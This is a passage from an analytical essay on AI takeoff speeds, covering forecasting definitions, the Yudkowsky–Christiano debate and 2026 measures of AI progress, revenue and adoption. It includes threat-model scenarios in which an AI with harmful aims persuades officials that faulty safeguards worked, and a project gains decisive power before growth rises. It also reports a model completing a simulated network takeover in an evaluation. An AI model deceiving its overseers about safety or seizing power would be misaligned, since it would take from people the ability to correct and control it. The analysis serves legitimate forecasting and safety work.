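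|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12 | 118 | 10% |
| 3 | 109 | 36 | 146 | 23% |
| 4 | 113 | 109 | 222 | 52% |
| 5 | 116 | 328 | 443 | 100% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to 74% in those five years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, total output would grow by only about 67% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The takeoff would count as fast, though people living through it might notice little difference.

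Large improvements can also have little effect on output. Suppose AI makes half of all goods, by cost, ten times cheaper to produce and leaves the cost of the rest unchanged. The same basket of goods would then cost 55% as much, so the same resources would produce about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI instead made the first half 10,000 times cheaper, those resources would produce about twice as many. As long as people want the two halves in the same proportions, the extra thousandfold improvement adds only about 10% to output.

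### Why output might rise too late

Kokotajlo objects that economic output is an effect of AI progress and may come long after it. He writes that using economic trends to predict AI is like using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. He is more concerned that the point of no return could come before economic growth rises at all.

AI could give a group a political or military advantage before it speeds up the whole economy, partly because new AI abilities tend to be very expensive at first. To speed up the whole economy, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant adviser. Companies also need years to design new products, test them and build factories, while wars and political struggles can end sooner, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

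An AI with harmful aims might not need to seize power openly. If the safety method had failed, the AI would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Governments could also keep their best AI secret, as in a cold war, so that it never reached the market.

Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start growing much faster until about 1850. Power can therefore shift long before economic growth speeds up. But those conquests took about two centuries and depended on far more than one technology, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could shift power in a few years. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

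Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that faster growth requires AI to take over an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, and by then it may also have the skills to bring about a point of no return. This is plausible, but the 30% is only an illustration, and the reply depends on which tasks AI takes over first. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano remained unconvinced, partly because Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products.

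Kokotajlo makes a strong case against using output as an alarm, since a government that waited for growth of 10% a year before acting might wait too long. His case that the point of no return will come before such growth is weaker, and he calls it inconclusive. His own definition also has a serious practical drawback, because people could argue for years about whether they had passed a point of no return. He suggests the market value of the leading AI companies as a better proxy than output. Market value can rise before output does because investors pay for expected profits, but it would also rise in a bubble.

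### A takeoff that is both fast and slow

Kokotajlo describes a possible future in which a government and a leading technology company pool their computers and build AI as capable as a person. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, but it predicts people well enough to neutralise its opponents. The dates and growth rates below are invented to show how the definitions would treat such a case. After the AI first appears, its cost falls tenfold each year.

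| Year | Event | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 3% |
| 1 | One project builds human-level AI at $10,000 an hour | 3% |
| 2 | Officials accept its faulty safeguards, and the point of no return passes | 3% |
| 3 | The AI costs $100 an hour | 8% |
| 4 | At $10 an hour, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 15% |
| 5 | Companies build factories and robots | 20% |
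| 6 | Construction continues | 25% |
| 7 | Robots build more robots | 40% |
| 8 | Output doubles within a year | 100% |

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because output grows 2.4-fold in years 4 to 7 and so doubles over four years before it doubles in one. It is fast by Kokotajlo's definition, because a single project took the lead and almost nobody had any warning. Davidson would count four years, a little longer than his median. He would not end the count in year 1, when the AI could already do everything, because few organisations would find it profitable at $10,000 an hour. Anyone watching only economic growth would have noticed nothing until year 3, a year after the point of no return.

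Kokotajlo also describes the reverse case, in which useful AI appears years before dangerous AI, many companies profit from it, and the public is thoroughly alarmed. But robots and self-driving cars take so long to spread that more advanced AI arrives before they have affected world output. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. He would call that takeoff slow, but it would be fast by Christiano's definition.

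### Two people dating different events

In 2021, Christiano argued about takeoff in a series of online conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary, presents Christiano as the leading defender of gradual progress but notes that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker AI would come before a very powerful one, but thought that this might not help anyone. He pointed out that one hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers also had earlier prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% more slowly. Christiano replied that people had to make the Wright Flyer much better before it was important. Aviation became an industry during that process, and the first machine's poor prospects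 help explain why so few people had worked on it.

These examples are compatible because Yudkowsky was describing a first demonstration and Christiano was describing when economic value arrives. The pile reached criticality in an afternoon and the Flyer left the ground in a morning, but neither had much effect until years later.

Yudkowsky's argument requires both a sharp threshold and AI that improves so quickly after crossing it that huge effects follow before anyone can respond. The atomic bomb is therefore a better comparison than the pile, whose builders kept the multiplication factor k only just above 1. Christiano answered that if one AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first. This assumes that the speed of self-improvement rises gradually from one AI to the next, which Yudkowsky denies.

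The dispute is about more than definitions, but the positions do not divide simply into fast and slow. Yudkowsky expects AI to have little effect on output before the end, because regulation and bureaucracy delay useful inventions. He argued that scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. His case for a fast takeoff therefore includes the expectation that economic value will arrive slowly, so weak economic growth today is not evidence against his view.

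Christiano's gradual view can also end very quickly. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each took half as long as the last, they would all fit within a year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to settle their disagreement with a bet. Christiano expected the income from AI products to rise fairly smoothly, and offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky's theory implied little about income before the catastrophe, so he was reluctant to name a figure.

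They also disagreed about what human evolution implies. Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for the ability to do science or build cities, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful. He argued that qualities people care about tend to improve gradually, though they can jump when nobody is trying to improve them. AI Impacts' survey gives this some support, since it found few jumps in direct measures of value. But the survey covers human inventions, so it cannot show whether a general ability to reason would also improve gradually.

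### Whether a first version has to be weak

Rob Bensinger, who joined a continuation of the debate, questioned any rule that first versions have little effect. He argued that physics does not depend on what people find important, so the power of a new device depends on how that particular device works.

Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 who learns from an alien that new physics will make it possible to build city-destroying bombs. That person would learn almost nothing about the bombs' power from records of the sizes of earlier ships and buildings, and would learn more from even a little rough physics. In the same way, he thought, the effect of the first AI that can do science should depend on what doing science makes possible, not on how well the first steam engine worked.

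Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a pattern can be a useful guide even when nobody knows its cause. If one technology in twenty has had an immediate and very large effect, he would start by giving a new technology about a 5% chance of having one, then adjust that estimate as he learned more. Learning that a bomb relies on entirely new physics would justify raising the estimate. He did not see an equivalent reason for AI, because human-level AI might just be a larger version of existing AI.

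Bensinger is right about the size of some performance jumps. The energy released by fission explains the power of the atomic bomb far better than any list of earlier inventions, and a formula for range gives the speed of the first missile to cross the Atlantic. But his argument is harder to apply to economic value. Physics determined YBCO's critical temperature, but not when manufacturers could make useful wire from it.

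Shah's method is sensible when one knows little, but his 5% was only an illustration. Sempere's rough range of 8 to 24% would give a higher starting point. The main disagreement, which the history of other technologies cannot settle, is whether general intelligence works in a fundamentally new way, as fission did compared with chemical explosives. Bensinger and Yudkowsky point to humans as evidence that a general ability to reason can transform the world. Shah sees no clear break between the networks of 2021 and a human brain.

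### Claims made in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. This statement refers mainly to a first demonstration, since a process that has started may still be weak. His proposal that companies coordinate the pace of progress refers to performance. Neither includes a date for large economic benefits.

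A paper published the same month by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others does give a date. According to the magazine Exame, it says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is a forecast of a first demonstration, based on a trend in performance. One successful project would confirm it, even if AI still failed at most others or cost more than the researchers it replaced.

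The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, also uses performance as its measure. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would progress in about three years from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working year. That would be extremely fast, but it would not be a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because each new record would follow the existing trend.

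These claims can all be true even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion will take decades. AI could automate a research project in 2028 before hospitals, factories or governments have changed how they work, so slow adoption that year would not show that the forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong.

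## Recent AI progress on the three measures

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5% on a new test of unfamiliar games. By early September the best score was 62.7%. Over the same months a broader index of AI ability kept rising at its earlier pace. The share of American firms using AI rose only from about 18% to about 22% in the eight months to July.

### The first completed network attack

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

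This was a first demonstration, even though Mythos finished the attack only three times in ten. The success rate rose from zero to 30% in April, but the improvement over earlier near misses was small when measured by the average number of steps completed. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* gives an average of 22 steps for Mythos and around 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

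A long task makes this kind of threshold effect likely, because the model has to get every step right. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and independent of each other:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The real steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 16 steps should have finished about one attempt in five, but no model before Mythos had ever finished. A few difficult steps probably stopped the earlier models.

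The improvement from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If both versions were equally capable, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

Models have also progressed quickly on AISI's other security tests. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. According to The Decoder, by May 2026 Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had departed sharply from earlier trends and saturated the tests, which were now too easy to measure further improvement. That may well be a performance jump in this one field, but nobody seems to have expressed its size in years of progress.

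### A test that went from 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. The table gives the record scores in 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Date | Model | Score |
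|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March score comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026), and the June score from Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms that the July score of 30.2% was the record at the time. The figure for GPT-5.6 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the test set-up, but the set-up was probably the standard one.

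This looks like a huge performance jump, but there is no earlier trend to measure it against. AI Impacts' method requires at least two earlier data points, and the test dates only from the first row of the table. ARC Prize's two older tests cannot be used to extend the trend back, because they measured reasoning about fixed puzzles, while this one measures learning by acting.

The first two scores are too close to zero to establish a trend. They could equally lie on a straight line that rises by around five points a year, which would put GPT-6 Astra about 12 years ahead of the trend, or on an exponential that triples every two or three months, which would put it well under a year ahead.

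The scores also don't measure how close the models were to playing well. ARC Prize describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading AI that has understood how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, models could have been getting steadily better at working out rules long before it affected their scores, just as aeroplanes were getting faster long before one could cross the Atlantic. This is plausible, but checking it would require a measure of partial understanding.

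The older tests had the opposite problem, because scores were already too close to 100% to rise much. Between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, scores rose from 92.5% to 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 97.5% to 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A test scored out of 100% can show rapid progress only while it is neither far too hard nor far too easy.

GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on how ARC Prize runs the test. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. This 37-point difference is larger than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

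OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that two settings of this kind tripled the company's scores. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, but the result still suggests that models could do more in the spring than their official scores implied, and that part of the apparent suddenness came from the test set-up.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly treats 62.7% as the score to compare with earlier ones. The newer scores are higher but harder to compare. On 17 November ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% in October and November. The same list puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its result with the Provider Adapter, so the 100% for GPT-6.2 should not be compared with 62.7% either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also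 combines results from both set-ups.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do, but says it is not claiming that the model matches people's general ability to learn. The description fits the record on these games, but whether it fits AI in general depends on results on other tests.

### An index that stayed on trend

The research group Epoch AI introduced its Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 because individual tests kept saturating. The index combines at least four test results for each model, drawn from more than three dozen tests. It uses the results of models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is, then gives each model a single score, so models that took different tests can appear on one scale. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains. Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5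 a score of 150. A score is therefore informative only when compared with another model's.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. About 1.07 years later, GPT-6 Astra reached 167. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the jump in years of progress is:

(167 − 150) / 14 − 1.07 ≈ 0.14 years

That is about seven weeks, or about three weeks with a trend of 15 points a year, which Epoch AI has also published. Both are far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

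This calculation is slightly circular, because the trend of 14 points a year includes most of the year being assessed. Using only the data available in August 2025 avoids this problem. The record had risen from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5, or about 14.8 points a year. Extending that trend would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's score to within about a point, and the model was about four weeks ahead of it.

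A few weeks is also less than the index can reliably measure. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds new results. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 instead of 167, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Fable 5.1 stood at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method, so comparing scores from different editions requires care.

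The largest departure from trend in the index came earlier, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released o1. At the previous rate of about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI, the gain would have taken about 1.6 years instead of half a year, so it was a jump of roughly 1.1 years.

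Progress then continued at nearly double the old rate, so the lasting change was in the speed of growth, as it was with American corn yields after 1936. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration, of 40% from October 2024, in the research group METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. This agreement gives the finding some support, but both series are short, and Epoch AI warns that the index is very uncertain before 2023.

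The ten-year threshold is of little use here. Ten years of progress at 14 points a year is 140 points, so a new model would have to score above 300 to count as a discontinuity. GPT-4, the best model in March 2023, scored 126, and the top score has risen by about 41 points since then. When progress is this fast, even a jump equal to one year of progress could be alarming.

The index can stay smooth while individual abilities jump, because it averages over many tests. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 but scored 161.6 on the index, slightly below Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from the month before. The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not explain the leap and that other independent tests suggested narrower gains. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all in the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games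 at the basic difficulty.

The timing of an advance can differ even between broad subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician could therefore date a clear advance to a release that set no record in software engineering.

The index is the better guide to general progress, because no single test or set-up can move it far. But a smooth average gives little reassurance about one particular ability, such as breaking into networks.

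### Revenue, adoption and finished software

AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent month over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, a figure that came from the company. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it close to $70 billion in late September, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

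At its 2025 growth rate, revenue would have reached $40 billion in about seven months, almost exactly when it did, and $70 billion in a little over twelve months. Axios reported that it reached $70 billion in nine months, so the September figure, if correct, is three or four months ahead of trend. However, a rise of up to 75% in less than seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reported figures may not measure the same thing. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites a single source who said that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

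Revenue is good evidence that customers expect AI to be useful. It is weaker evidence of benefit, since it includes spending by firms that are still experimenting and does not subtract the cost of providing the service.

Adoption has been slower. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If every firm will eventually use AI, a logistic curve through those two points has a slope b of about 0.38 a year:

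10–90 time = 4.4 / 0.38 ≈ 12 years

The survey figures suggest that AI is spreading among firms about as fast as hybrid corn spread in New York, and roughly three times as fast as electric motors spread through factories. If only half of all firms will ever use AI, the 10–90 time is about nine years. Two rounded figures are too little for a reliable estimate, and rounding alone could put the first result anywhere from about 10 to 15 years. The survey also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI.

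Software should be among the first places to show a large benefit, because programmers adopted AI early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. They found no matching rise in downloads, which are the closest of the three outcomes to economic value.

A gap of this size can easily arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, while deciding what to build, testing and approval take as long as before. The whole job then goes only 1.3 times as fast. The gap might shrink somewhat as firms reorganise, and measured productivity could lag for the reason behind the productivity J-curve. But the lack of extra downloads may also mean that users did not much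 want the additional software.

Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The markers applied the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, met the standard for an employee.

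Hong and colleagues suggest why high scores bring less benefit than expected. Test designers often aim to separate new models from old ones, not to compare them with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to mark. Companies also sometimes train models for the test. These are good reasons to distrust a single score. Still, 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample, and a report that meets two thirds of the requirements could save its author a lot of time or none, depending on how hard the remaining third is to fix.

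The price of AI work may be changing faster than its quality. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. Those are OpenAI's own results. If customers see similar savings, jobs that were too expensive to give to AI in September could have become worthwhile by December, with hardly any change in performance.

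### Benefits inside the AI laboratories

AI companies can benefit from their own models before most other firms do, because they have the necessary skills, don't need to be persuaded to adopt the models, and can use them before release. Almost all the evidence about this comes from the companies themselves.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. As an adoption curve, this is very abrupt, with most of the rise from 10% to 90% taking little more than a year. Hybrid corn took over four years to make the same rise in Iowa. But the share of code measures activity, like the 180% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, and a model that writes long programs will raise it without necessarily saving anyone's time.

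Research speed is closer to what Anthropic wants, and the company has not found a sustained doubling of it. This finding is also self-reported, but it is reasonably consistent with the code figure. To double the speed of research, AI has to halve the time it takes. If writing code used to take 40% of that time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make research only about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

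The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests include finding why experiments failed, speeding up calculations on OpenAI's chips and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi notes a very large jump on the last of these but a fall in some other scores, and doubts that the tests are enough to give a good picture. The tests measure performance on research tasks, so meeting the threshold does not show that OpenAI's research has become faster.

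Faster research matters more than other benefits because it can feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues wrote about such feedback loops in September 2026. Whether a loop of this kind fades or grows depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster, the extra research produces AI that adds another 5%, and the next round adds 2.5%. The gains then add up to 20% and stop:

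10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

Fermi's team used the same sum to work out how close a pile was to the threshold. If each round added at least as much as the one before, the total would keep growing until something else limited it, such as the supply of chips. Anthropic's finding is about how much faster research has become so far, and it provides little evidence about the ratio between one round and the next. Estimating that ratio would require comparable measurements of research speed over several generations of models, preferably made by someone outside the companies.
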